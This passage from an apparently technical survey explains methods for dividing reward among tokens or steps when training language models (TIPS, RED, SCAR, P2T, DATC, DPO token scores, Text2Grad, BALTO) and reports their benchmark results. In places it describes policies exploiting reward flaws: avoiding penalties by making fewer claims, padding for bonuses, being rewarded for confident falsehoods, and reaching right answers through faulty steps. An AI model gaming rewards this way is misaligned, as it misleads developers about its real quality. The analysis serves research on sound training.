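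DeepSeek's results show that a policy can learn to solve hard problems without step labels when a program can check the answers, but they don't establish that the policy's steps are correct. Zheng and colleagues argue that the many faulty steps behind right answers in ProcessBench point to a limitation of this kind of training.

### Step checking learned from whole-solution labels

A model can also learn to find faulty steps from labels that cover only the whole solution. In TIPS, the method of Fan and colleagues, a language model reads someone else's solution, reasons about it in writing, then labels each step as right or wrong and gives a verdict on the whole solution. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. GRPO applies the resulting credit to every token, including the reasoning and the step labels.

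A model that checks the steps carefully should reach the right verdict more often, so training reinforces careful checking. With only 3,200 labelled solutions, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. The gain depended largely on written reasoning. In a test on a related model that reasons less extensively, TIPS raised the score by 13.9 points when the model wrote out its reasoning, but by 0.7 points when it gave only labels.

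Fan and colleagues support the idea with an inequality from information theory:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\geq\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the written reasoning $Z$ gives about the true step labels $Y$ beyond what the network's initial reading $R$ provides. $H(D \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the correct verdict $D$ after that reading. $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty that corresponds to the model's rate of wrong verdicts, $P_e$. The last term is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain even if the step labels were known.

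Suppose that half of the solutions are correct, the initial reading gives no hint which, and the step labels fully determine the verdict. If the model's verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, the reasoning must contain at least $1 - 0.47 - 0 = 0.53$ bits about the steps. The verdict has only two possible values, so this bound cannot exceed one bit, but picking out one faulty step from ten equally likely ones takes 3.3 bits. Reasoning could therefore satisfy the inequality by establishing only that some step was wrong. The theorem does not show that TIPS teaches a model to locate errors; the evidence for that comes from its test scores.

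The inequality indicates that the method should work when the verdict is hard to guess without reasoning, training makes the verdicts more accurate, and the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome. Fan and colleagues add that the model must already be able to check a solution step by step. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was weaker at this, its verdicts improved quickly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. It had apparently learned to recognise wrong solutions without finding the errors. They suggest stopping training when the verdicts stop improving and the written reasoning starts to get shorter.

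Fan and colleagues consider the link between correct steps and a correct outcome strong in mathematics, although the faulty Omni-MATH solutions with right answers show that it weakens on hard problems. The link is even weaker for AI agents that search the web or use other tools. On a test of finding an agent's first faulty action, TIPS raised the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy from 43.7% to 49.1%, a much smaller gain than in mathematics. An agent may fail because it never took a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, and then no single step is clearly wrong.

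All these methods judge only the steps that a model writes down. Uesato and colleagues caution that these steps do not necessarily represent the reasoning inside the network.

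## Dividing a whole-answer score among its parts

TIPS obtains step judgments from whole-solution labels by having a model write out its reasoning. It takes less work to divide the single score a reward model gives an answer among the answer's tokens or sentences, because this requires no new labels. Some methods do this with a finished reward model, while others change the training so that the model's intermediate scores are meaningful.

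A total can be divided in many ways, as the three splits of answer A showed, so each method needs an assumption about where the score comes from.

### Attention weights

Most language models and reward models are transformers, in which each token's representation draws on those of earlier tokens. Attention weights determine how much it draws on each one. They are never negative and add up to one. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look at the last layer of the reward model, at the token where it computes its score, and divide the score according to the weights there:

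$$r_t = c\,\alpha_t\, r(x, y) + (1 - c)\, r(x, y)\,[t = T]$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight on token $t$, rescaled so that the weights on the answer's tokens add up to one, and $T$ is the last token. The developer chooses $c$ between 0 and 1. At $c = 0$ the whole score stays on the last token, and at $c = 1$ it is divided entirely in proportion to the attention weights. The reward model has already computed these weights, so dividing the score takes almost no extra computation. The credits still add up to the original score, so the best policy stays the same.

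Suppose the false third sentence of answer A gets 40% of the attention and each of the other sentences gets 15%. With $c = 1$, the false sentence receives 0.48 of the 1.2 points and the others receive 0.18 each. But the reward model may have attended to the third sentence because something was wrong with it. Attention can show that a passage mattered, but not whether it raised or lowered the score.

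*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection and adds that much of a network's processing happens before the last layer. In its example sentence from a film review, attention gave much of the credit to the final full stop. Chan and colleagues report that using attention to assign credit made training faster and more stable, but *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that it did worse than ordinary PPO at training models to answer questions.

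### Changes in the score as the answer grows

A reward model can output a number after every token, although standard training uses only the last one. RED takes the change from one number to the next as the token's credit:

$$r_t = r(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

where $y_{\le t}$ is the answer up to and including token $t$. The same calculation works for sentences. If the score is 0 at the prompt, 0.4 after the first sentence, −0.5 after the second and −0.2 after the third, the sentences' credits are 0.4, −0.9 and 0.3. They add up to −0.2, the final score minus the score at the prompt. Every answer to a prompt has the same starting score, so the best policy again stays the same.

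RED adds very little computation, because the network already computes a representation at every token and RED only has to apply the final layer to each one. Unlike attention, it can assign negative credit.

This method is weak because a standard reward model's earlier outputs are mostly noise. If one output is a point too high by chance, its token gets a point too much credit and the next token gets a point too little. In the Llama-based model that Nikulkov measured, the output typically jumped by about 3 points from one token to the next.

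How much harm errors in the token rewards do depends on the training algorithm. Some algorithms credit each token with the sum of the rewards from that token onwards. With RED, this sum is $r(x, y) - r(x, y_{\le t-1})$. The second term, the reward model's output for the answer before token $t$, acts as a baseline, so errors in it add noise without changing the average update. If an algorithm instead relies on each token's own reward, the errors go directly into the update.

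Li and colleagues report that RED improved on PPO in question answering with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They also argue that a division of the score need not be optimal to help training.

### Scoring the answer with parts left out

SCAR borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a group's earnings among its members. Imagine adding the sentences of an answer one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much each one changes the score when it arrives. A sentence's Shapley value is its average change over all orders:

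$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N - |S| - 1)!}{N!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of sentences, $S$ is any set of sentences without sentence $i$, and $v(S)$ is the reward model's score for an answer that contains only the sentences in $S$. An empty answer counts as zero.

Suppose that sentence 1 alone scores 0.4, sentence 2 alone scores −0.5, and the two together score −0.3.

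| Order | Change from sentence 1 | Change from sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 0.4 | −0.7 |
| 2, then 1 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0.3 | −0.6 |

RED would use only the order the policy wrote the sentences in, and would give credits of 0.4 and −0.7. The Shapley values also account for how much sentence 1 helps when sentence 2 is already there. The Shapley values always add up to the full score, which is −0.3 here.

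The exact calculation needs a score for every subset of the parts. Five sentences need 32 scores, and 20 sentences need about a million. Cao and colleagues reduce the number by dividing text into phrases or sentences instead of tokens, and by arranging these parts in nested groups. When they calculate a part's contribution, they add or remove each of the other groups only as a whole. The number of scores then grows with the square of the number of parts.

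Cao and colleagues replace the missing parts of a text with blanks, so the reward model also has to score incomplete texts. Reward models do not normally train on such texts, so their scores may be unreliable. Cao and colleagues note that it would be better to keep the chosen parts and have the policy fill in the rest, but that would require generating far more text. They also acknowledge that the method does not suit scoring by a program that checks only a final answer.

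In the film review, SCAR gave negative credit to words in "disturbing to sit through" and its highest credit to "moving". When used to train a model to write summaries, SCAR produced an average reward of 4.35, compared with 2.85 for attention credit, 1.68 when every token got an equal share and 1.60 when the whole score stayed at the end. A language model acting as judge preferred SCAR's summaries to those from standard training 61.2% of the time. SCAR's gain did not come merely from spreading the reward out, since equal shares did much worse.

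SCAR needed so much computation to score single tokens that it achieved lower rewards than attention credit in the same processor time. When it scored phrases instead, it achieved higher rewards than the other methods in the same time.

### Estimating the effect of each token with gradients

A network represents each token it reads as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The gradient of the score shows how a small change in each embedding would change the score, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for all tokens at once. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, use this to estimate what would happen if a neutral token replaced token $i$. Their method is called P2T. The estimated influence of the token is

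$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R \cdot (e_i - e_{\text{neutral}})$$

where $R$ is the score, $e_i$ is the token's embedding and $e_{\text{neutral}}$ is the embedding of a padding token, which hardly ever occurs inside a solution. Making the replacements one by one would take 500 extra passes for a 500-token text, whereas P2T needs one forward and one backward pass. The estimate assumes that the score changes in a straight line between the two embeddings, which is only roughly true for a replacement this large.

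P2T divides the scores of a process reward model, so it starts from step scores and not from a single score for the answer. If a step has the score $R_s$, each of its tokens receives

$$R_i = R_s + 0.5\, w_i R_s, \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}$$

The vertical bars remove the sign of the influence. Suppose a step scores 1, one token raised the score by 0.6, another lowered it by 0.4, and a third had no effect. Their rewards are 1.3, 1.2 and 1.0, so the token that lowered the score gets a larger reward than the one that had no effect. These rewards do not add up to the step's score, so the guarantee that the best policy stays the same does not apply.

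Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, take a gradient from an ordinary whole-answer reward model and combine it with the policy's probabilities. Their method, DATC, starts from GRPO, which gives every token the answer's advantage $A$, and multiplies it by a weight:

$$A_t = A\, w_t, \qquad w_t = T\, \frac{e^{A d_t / \tau}}{\sum_j e^{A d_j / \tau}}$$

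Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights are spread. The number $d_t$ estimates whether making token $t$ more likely would raise or lower the score, given that other tokens must then become less likely.

The weights average one, and they change how an answer's credit is distributed but not its sign. For three tokens with $A d_t / \tau$ equal to 1, 0 and −1, the weights are 2.00, 0.73 and 0.27. If the answer has a positive advantage, training still reinforces the third token, but less than the others. Hu and colleagues limited the weights to between 0.25 and 4 in their experiments.

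The policy's probabilities have a large effect on $d_t$. If the policy chooses between only two tokens, and gives probability $p$ to the one it writes, the formula reduces to

$$d_t = 2p(1-p)^2 \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the estimated difference in score between the written token and the alternative, in units of the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. For $p = 0.5$ this is $0.25\Delta$, and for $p = 0.99$ it is about $0.0002\Delta$. A false claim that the policy writes with near certainty therefore gets almost the same weight as a neutral token, even if the reward model clearly penalises it. This makes sense for choosing updates, since one small update can do little to a nearly certain token, but it is a drawback for finding errors.

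DATC increased total processor time by 5.7% to 9.1%. To compare it with other methods, Hu and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each method. The table shows the share of comparisons in which each trained model's answer beat the reference answer on two benchmarks of open-ended requests.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4% | 28.5% |
| RED | 13.2% | 22.3% |
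| P2T | 36.4% | 29.7% |
| DATC | 49.6% | 39.3% |
| DATC, weights shuffled within each answer | 32.6% | 27.0% |

RED did much worse than giving every token the same credit, plausibly because the earlier outputs were noisy. P2T made little difference here. Shuffling DATC's weights removed its whole advantage, so it matters which tokens get the high weights. DATC's gain also depended on the starting model. For a version of Qwen3 already tuned to follow instructions, DATC raised the AlpacaEval result only from 72.8% to 73.7%, which is within the variation between its training runs.

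### The meaning of DPO's token scores

DPO takes an answer's score from the policy's probabilities. Like the drift penalty, this score is a sum with one term for each token:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Rafailov and colleagues, in their 2024 follow-up to DPO, worked out what one of these terms means. Let $s$ be the text so far, $a$ the next token and $s'$ the text with $a$ added. Let $V(s)$ be the highest expected total of future rewards, minus drift penalties, that any policy can obtain from $s$. At each point, the best policy chooses its probabilities to maximise

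$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \left[ r(s, a) + V(s') - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(a \mid s)} \right]$$

This has the same form as the problem for whole answers, with $r(s, a) + V(s')$ in place of the answer's score. The solution has the same form too:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{start}}(a \mid s)\; e^{\left(r(s, a) + V(s') - V(s)\right)/\beta}$$

Subtracting $V(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

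$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(a \mid s)} = r(s, a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

A perfectly trained policy's score for a token is therefore the token's own reward plus the change in expected future value, $V$. If the reward comes only at the end, every earlier token's score is the change in $V$. The blame goes to the token that makes a bad ending likely, which may come before the error.

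The drift penalty $\beta$ affects where that is. Suppose that the starting model can open an answer in two ways, each with a 50% chance. One opening always leads to a final score of 1.2. The other is a true sentence, which the model follows with a false claim 90% of the time, for a final score of 0.2, and with a correct one 10% of the time, for 1.2. If the policy writes the true sentence and then the false claim, a perfectly trained policy gives them these scores:

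| $\beta$ | True sentence | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.09 | −0.88 |
| 1 | −0.51 | −0.16 |

With a weak penalty, the best policy can still choose the correct continuation after the true sentence for only a small penalty, so nearly all the blame goes to the false claim. With a strong penalty, the best policy has to stay close to the starting model and will probably make the false claim. The expected value has already fallen by the end of the true sentence, so most of the blame goes to that sentence.

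This division is potential shaping with $V$ as the potential, so the comparisons used in training give no reason to prefer it to other divisions. It comes from DPO's formula, and a real policy only approximates it.

The original evidence that DPO scores identify errors was a few examples. In the main one, Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and changed the salary offer from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. They then coloured each token by its DPO score, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The altered words stood out, and the scores of the other tokens changed little. Rafailov and colleagues described these observations as qualitative and called for larger studies.

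Later evidence gives less support to the idea that a whole-answer score can be divided precisely among tokens. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) cites a finding that DPO can give disproportionate weight to punctuation and line breaks. It also reports that the tokens with the largest scores kept changing during training. In a related test, a small network computed a weight for each token from the size of its score and the starting model's uncertainty. Only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth by weight early in training were still there at the end, compared with the 20% expected if the two rankings were unrelated.

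Zhao and colleagues conclude that the noise reflects an early stage of training and is not an inherent limit of DPO scores. The rankings do become more stable as training proceeds. But a stable ranking can still be wrong, and they did not compare the rankings with known errors.

### Training every prefix to predict the final score

Nikulkov deals with RED's main weakness by training the earlier outputs of the reward model. The method adds two terms to the usual Bradley–Terry loss for each answer. If $r_k$ is the output after token $k$ and $K$ is the last token, the added terms are

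$$0.01 \sum_{k<K} (r_k - \bar r_K)^2 \;+\; 0.1 \sum_{k<K} (r_k - \bar r_{k+1})^2$$

The bars mark values that the update treats as fixed. The first term penalises an output for differing from the final score, and the second for differing from the next output. Because the targets are fixed, training moves the earlier outputs towards the later ones without pulling the final score towards the noise.

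Training on squared differences makes the outputs forecasts of the final score. Suppose that answers beginning with a certain sentence end up with a score of 2 half of the time and 0 the other half. The network receives only the opening, so it must give the same number in both cases, and the mean, 1, has the smallest average squared error. The second term moves the outputs towards the same result step by step, since an average of later averages is the overall average. These are also the two standard ways to train a value model, so the reward model learns to be a value model as well, from the same comparisons and with no additional network.

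With the largest model, at 32 billion parameters, accuracy halfway through the answers rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while final accuracy hardly changed, from 93.5% to 93.6%. Some of the smaller models gained little, and the one with 1.7 billion parameters reached only 57.6% at the halfway point. In the Llama-based model, the typical jump between tokens fell from about 3 points to about 0.25.

DPO-style training also produced useful scores for half-answers, ranking 73.6% to 79.8% of the pairs correctly across the seven models. But it was less accurate on complete answers and, unlike Nikulkov's method, improved little with model size.

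In the Fibonacci list with 10 in place of 8, the score from Nikulkov's model falls sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers as the correct numbers follow. The score also falls when the prompt is for ten numbers and the list continues to an eleventh. When a solution to a short algebra problem goes from $2y = 2$ to $y = 2$, the score drops at the tokens that contain the mistake.

A falling score does not always indicate an error, so a developer who flagged every fall would also flag correct text. When the question is what the capital of Italy is, an answer that begins "It is" loses points before it reaches "Rome", because the reward model gives direct answers higher scores. In the answer "Rome, also known as The Eternal City", the score falls when the extra phrase begins and partly recovers once the phrase turns out to be true.

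The outputs are also only approximate forecasts. Nikulkov found that they started too low for answers judges preferred and too high for those judges rejected, and that the gap narrowed as the answers went on. The outputs often jumped sharply at the end marker. Until then, the answer could still have added something right or wrong.

Nikulkov also used the model in PPO as both the reward model and the value model. With the model fixed, this reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. A separate comparison trained a small add-on for the value predictions, and a language model judged the resulting policy about equal to one from ordinary PPO. The experiments used $\lambda = 1$, where the value model provides only a baseline. They therefore show that the method saves computation, but do not test whether its token scores help when used as local credit to train the policy.

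### Comparing the answers token by token

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, apply the Bradley–Terry model to tokens instead of whole answers. Their method, TBPO, assumes that at each position $t$ the winner's token beats the loser's with probability

$$\sigma\left( S(s_t^{\text{win}}, y_t^{\text{win}}) - S(s_t^{\text{lose}}, y_t^{\text{lose}}) \right)$$

where $S$ is a score for a token given the text before it. One version uses the expected future reward as $S$, and another uses the advantage. Since the two answers usually have different openings, a correction allows for how promising each opening already was.

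The only label is still the verdict on the whole answers. If the judge preferred answer A, TBPO treats the tokens of A's false third sentence as preferred to whatever answer B has at the same positions. The assumption gives every position a training signal but adds no information about where the error is. Nguyen and colleagues report better results than DPO at following instructions and writing summaries, so the method may still be a good way to train a policy.

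### How well these methods find errors

The best test of a method is whether it finds errors that people have located independently. Nikulkov used ProcessBench, which tests whether a method can find the first faulty step in a maths solution. Nikulkov judged each step by measuring how much the score changed over it and applying a cut-off.

| Method | Training labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nikulkov's method | Final answer right or wrong | 44.9 |
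| DPO-style scores | Final answer right or wrong | 43.2 |
| Attention credit | Final answer right or wrong | 24.7 |
| Nikulkov's method | Preference comparisons | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Steps | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Steps | 78.3 |

The first four models are versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Nikulkov's method and DPO-style scoring find many errors without step labels, more than an arbitrary division of the score would find. But the large Qwen model does much better. The 7-billion-parameter version is nearly as good, so size is not the main reason for the gap. Part of it may come from the starting model, because the Qwen models specialise in mathematics.

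Training on step labels does not guarantee a good result either. Two other Llama-based models in the same comparison were trained on step labels and scored only 28.4 and 26.6.

Attention credit did poorly even though Nikulkov read it from the same network that reached 44.9. The network's outputs contained information about the errors that its attention weights did not show.

The method's average score of 44.9 is somewhat inflated because Nikulkov chose the cut-offs for the Llama-based models on GSM8K, the easiest of the four problem sets, and then included GSM8K in the average. On the other three sets, Nikulkov's method averages 36.9, compared with 33.6 for DPO-style scoring and 75.3 for the large Qwen model.

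The result for preference comparisons, which is more relevant to ordinary RLHF, was 23.7 with the same method and starting model. Those comparisons covered general requests, so the test partly measured transfer to mathematics. Still, the model's forecasts of which answer people would prefer were accurate halfway through an answer but gave little help in finding a faulty step. Predicting the winner is a different task because it requires only recognising which answer looks better so far, which a model can do from the general quality of the text.

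Whole-solution labels alone do not explain the low scores, because TIPS was also trained on such labels and reached 85.2. However, TIPS generates written reasoning before its judgment, while the Llama-based models score solutions in a single pass.

### Better training without correct blame

Most of the evidence for these methods is that policies improved when trained on the divided score. That is a good reason to use a method, but weak evidence that it identifies the tokens at fault.

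P2T shows the difference. The table gives the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven maths benchmarks after different kinds of training.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, final answers only | 48.0% |
| With a score for each step | 50.6% |
| With P2T, ignoring the sign of each token's influence | 53.8% |
| With P2T, using the sign | 52.6% |

Dividing the step scores among tokens clearly helped. But the version that used the sign of each token's influence, rewarding tokens that raised a step's score and penalising those that lowered it, did worse than the version that ignored the sign. The latter gives extra reward to influential tokens in a good step even when they lowered its score. Wu, Tan and colleagues suggest that the positive and negative terms may be out of balance within a step. The estimated signs may also be unreliable. In either case, much of the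 gain seems to come from concentrating training on influential tokens, whether they raised or lowered the score.

A token's measured influence also depends partly on the neutral token that replaces it. When the replacement was the marker that ends a conversational turn, accuracy fell to 50.3%, slightly below that of step scores without any division. That marker signals to the reward model that the solution is complete, so inserting it changes more than the content of one token.

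Zhao and colleagues' method likewise uses the size of DPO's token scores and ignores their sign. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, dividing credit this way raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 40.8% to 50.6%. But it lowered the score on MT-Bench, which tests conversations with several turns, from 8.2 to 6.9 out of 10.

Hu and colleagues' shuffling test provides stronger evidence that the location of credit matters, because shuffling keeps the weights' values but changes their positions. But the test shows only that DATC's weights suit the reward model and the policy. To link the weights to actual errors, Hu and colleagues offer four coloured excerpts. In one, an answer lists the rainforest's rainfall under the heading "Tap water", and "water" gets a high weight for suppression. In another, an answer corrects "Greek Empire" to "more accurately, Ancient Greece", and the highest weight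 falls on "accurately" rather than on the corrected name.

### Errors that the reward model misses

All these methods explain a model's score, so they cannot identify an error that did not affect it. In the Schrödinger's cat example, the wrong word lowered the score by only 0.01. If the credits given to the parts add up to the score, the totals for the true sentence and the false one differ by only 0.01. Individual tokens may still receive quite different credits in the two sentences, but those differences will almost entirely cancel out when added together.

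Credit can be misleading when the reward model rewards some feature of a false passage. Suppose the third sentence of answer A is false but sounds confident, and the reward model adds 0.5 points for the confidence and deducts nothing for the falsehood. A perfect Shapley calculation would then give that sentence positive credit. The credit would correctly describe the score, but a policy trained on it would learn to write more such sentences, and would learn this faster than it would from the whole-answer score.

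Missing content is another problem, because no token contains it. If an answer leaves out a necessary warning, a forecast such as Nikulkov's can fall only once it becomes clear that the warning is not coming. That may be at the end marker, far from where the warning belonged.

Divided scores are still useful for checking the reward model. Nikulkov points out that a reward model for safety should lower its score when unsafe content appears, so an increase at that point would indicate a fault in its training. Similarly, a developer who knows that the third sentence of answer A is false can check the credit that sentence received. If it is positive, the reward model needs correcting before any policy trains on it. But the developer has to learn from another source that the sentence is false.

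## Using written criticism and fact checks to locate errors

Written criticism can show which part of an answer is wrong. For example, a critic might write that the Earth is closest to the Sun in January, not farthest away. A reader can match this comment to the third sentence of answer A. To train a policy on the comment, a developer has to automate this matching and convert the result into numbers.

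Some parts of a criticism help more than others. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had one model plant errors in good answers to difficult questions, then asked other models to improve the answers with different amounts of feedback. The table shows how often the revised answer no longer contained the error.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
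|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A description of the problem helped more than a verdict alone, and a correction helped most. The smaller model gained far more than the larger one, probably because it found fewer errors by itself.

### From a critique to token rewards

*TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses written critiques to train a model in three steps. In the first, GPT-4o reasons about an answer, writes a one-paragraph critique, and quotes the good and bad passages it refers to. The quotes must match the answer exactly so that a program can find their tokens, and fewer than 2.5% failed to match.

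Next, the researchers train a reward model on these examples. The model is a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that writes a critique and a list of quoted passages instead of producing a number. Each token in a good passage then receives +1, each token in a bad passage receives −1, and every other token receives 0.

Finally, the policy generates new answers, the reward model generates critiques of them, and PPO trains the policy using the token rewards and the usual drift penalty. The wording of the critiques has no direct effect at this stage, because PPO uses only the numbers.

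In one example from Text2Grad, a function had to test two strings joined in both possible orders, but the policy's code never joined them. An ordinary reward model scored the code −2. Text2Grad's reward model quoted the faulty loop and described the missing checks. After training, the policy rewrote those lines and the function passed its tests.

PPO also applies part of a penalty to tokens before the quoted passage, because a token's advantage includes later rewards, reduced by a constant factor for each token in between. With a factor of 0.95, a token 20 places before a penalised one receives 36% of the penalty, before accounting for the value model's predictions. Tokens after the penalised one receive none of it.

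The next table compares Text2Grad with ordinary PPO. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference summary on a scale from 0 to 1. The code column gives the average share of problems solved on the first attempt.

| Training | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Code | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, one score per answer | 0.262 | 62.5% | 32.4% |
| Text2Grad, no reasoning before marking | 0.275 | 59.2% | 28.6% |
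| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1% | 34.7% |

When GPT-4o marked passages without reasoning first, the policy scored below ordinary PPO on two of the three tests. Local rewards therefore help only if the marks are good, and the marks seem to improve when GPT-4o writes an explanation first. Marking more of the text can lower the score. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o label individual tokens throughout each summary, it labeled about 70% of them, including many function words, and the ROUGE-L score fell to 0.196. Replacing GPT-4o's feedback with human feedback gave 0.286, so the gain over PPO does not depend on using GPT-4o as the critic.

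The trained reward model only partly reproduces GPT-4o's marks. Of the tokens that the reward model marked as bad, GPT-4o had also marked 84% as bad in code and 46% in general questions. For general questions, the reward model also missed 78% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as bad. Yet people who checked samples of the annotations accepted 82% to 94% of them. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about where an error starts and ends, or which of several real errors to quote, as it is when people highlight errors.

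A reward model can also criticise an answer by rewriting it. In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues train one on ordinary comparisons to turn the rejected answer into the preferred one and to leave the preferred one unchanged. Each token in the policy's answer gets +1 until the answer first differs from the rewrite. After that, a token gets −1 if the reward model would not have written it next, and 0 otherwise.

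This works without any new labels, but locating the differences helped more on some tasks than on others. With a 7-billion-parameter model, summaries of dialogues beat the starting model's 81% of the time, compared with 54% after ordinary PPO. When Zhou and colleagues added the token rewards into one score for the whole answer, the figure was still 78%, so most of the gain came from the new kind of reward model. On safety, the figure was 81% with token rewards, 64% with the single score and 60% after ordinary PPO, so the token rewards mattered more there. However, a true sentence can lose credit just because its wording differs from the rewrite's.

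### Checking one claim at a time

A critic who reads a whole answer may overlook a false statement. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by listing the factual claims first. A language model extracts each claim that it can check and decides whether a reference document supports it. If the document doesn't support a claim, the model looks for the smallest part that is wrong. For example, in the claim that revenue "declined by 11.4% in 2024", only "11.4%" might be wrong.

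In a test on financial questions, an average of 2.8% of the tokens in an answer were wrong, but almost 95% of groups of eight answers included at least one answer with an error. When GRPO penalizes an answer for such an error, it penalizes every token equally, so most of the penalty falls on correct text.

Penalising only the wrong tokens creates another problem, because a policy can avoid penalties by making fewer claims. A fixed bonus for each supported token instead encourages padding, because a longer answer can receive more reward, as with the rewards based on human marks. Each added claim is also another chance of error. If each claim is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, an answer with 10 claims is free of errors about 60% of the time, and one with 20 claims about 36% of the time.

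BALTO makes the bonuses and penalties within an answer cancel. If $N^-$ is the number of wrong tokens and $N^+$ the number of supported ones, the advantage of token $t$ is

$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the token is wrong} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if it belongs to a supported claim} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With four wrong tokens and 40 supported ones, each supported token gets +0.1, and the total is zero. An answer with no errors produces no update, so the policy gets no reward for adding safe claims to it. Oddly, a true statement gets more reward in a worse answer. With four wrong tokens and only four supported ones, each supported token gets +1.

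The researchers tested this rule on the financial questions with Qwen3-8B. Informativeness compares the information in an answer with that in the untrained model's answer.

| Credit for each supported token | Answers without an error | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 36.1% |
| 0.3 | 40.6% | 62.4% |
| 1 | 49.6% | 77.4% |
| Balanced | 92.5% | 57.9% |

These results fit the explanation, although the comparison measures information, not length. Penalising only the wrong part of each false claim also helped. When Li and colleagues penalised the whole claim instead, the share of error-free answers fell to 82.4% and informativeness fell to 46.8%.

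Much of the improvement comes from simply checking claims. GRPO with a single reward for each answer, equal to the share of its claims that were correct, raised the rate of error-free answers from 34.6% to 91.7%, with informativeness of 51.1%. BALTO's token-level credit added less than one point to the error-free rate and about seven points to informativeness.

Balancing does not fully prevent the loss of information either. Li and colleagues multiply the two measures to get a combined score. On two of three benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored lower after training than the untrained model, and on the financial questions its score fell from 57.1 to 37.3.

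The method also checks whether a document supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. For answer A, the developer would need a reliable source on the Earth's orbit. If the source gave the wrong month, training would reward the policy for repeating the mistake.

### Lists of criteria

Rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, need no reference document. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 writes weighted criteria for each prompt before the policy answers it. Another model then gives the answer 1 for each criterion it fully meets, 0.5 for each it partly meets and 0 for each it does not meet. The rubric score is the weighted average of these values.

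Two answers about January could get these judgments:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the facts correctly | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains the tilt of the Earth's axis | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Is easy to follow | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The separate judgments show that A failed on accuracy and the other answer failed on clarity. But they do not show which of A's five sentences is false, and the final score of 0.6 does not even show which quality failed.

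Rubrics can still improve a judge's accuracy. Weng and colleagues combine theirs with an overall rating and with programs that check exact requirements such as length. On RewardBench 2, this combination raised the accuracy of a Qwen3.5 judge from 80.0% to 85.1%. The gain was 9.2 points for precise instructions but only 2.7 for factual accuracy, where a rubric can require correct facts without supplying them.

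*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) locates errors within an answer by training a separate model to estimate how relevant each token is to a given criterion. In its examples, the tokens that break a requirement get high relevance, so two answers with the same rubric score can receive different token-level updates.

### Finding the tokens behind each reward

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method for finding the tokens relevant to each reward without a separate model. The method applies to policies that receive several rewards at once. For example, when a policy writes a database query, one checker tests the format, another tests whether the query runs, and a third tests whether it returns the right result.

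Each checker relies on some information, such as an error message or the correct query. After the policy writes an answer, the method runs the policy over the same text twice, first with every checker's information in the prompt and then with one checker's information left out. If the policy's predicted probabilities at a token change a lot, that token is relevant to that checker's reward.

In one example, a query read from a table called "telefone", which did not exist. Removing the database's error message changed the predictions mostly at that word, so the word received most of the penalty for the query's failure to run.

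The size of the change, $q_{k,t}$ for reward $k$ and token $t$, runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap. The method multiplies the reward's advantage by the weight

$$w_{k,t} = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}$$

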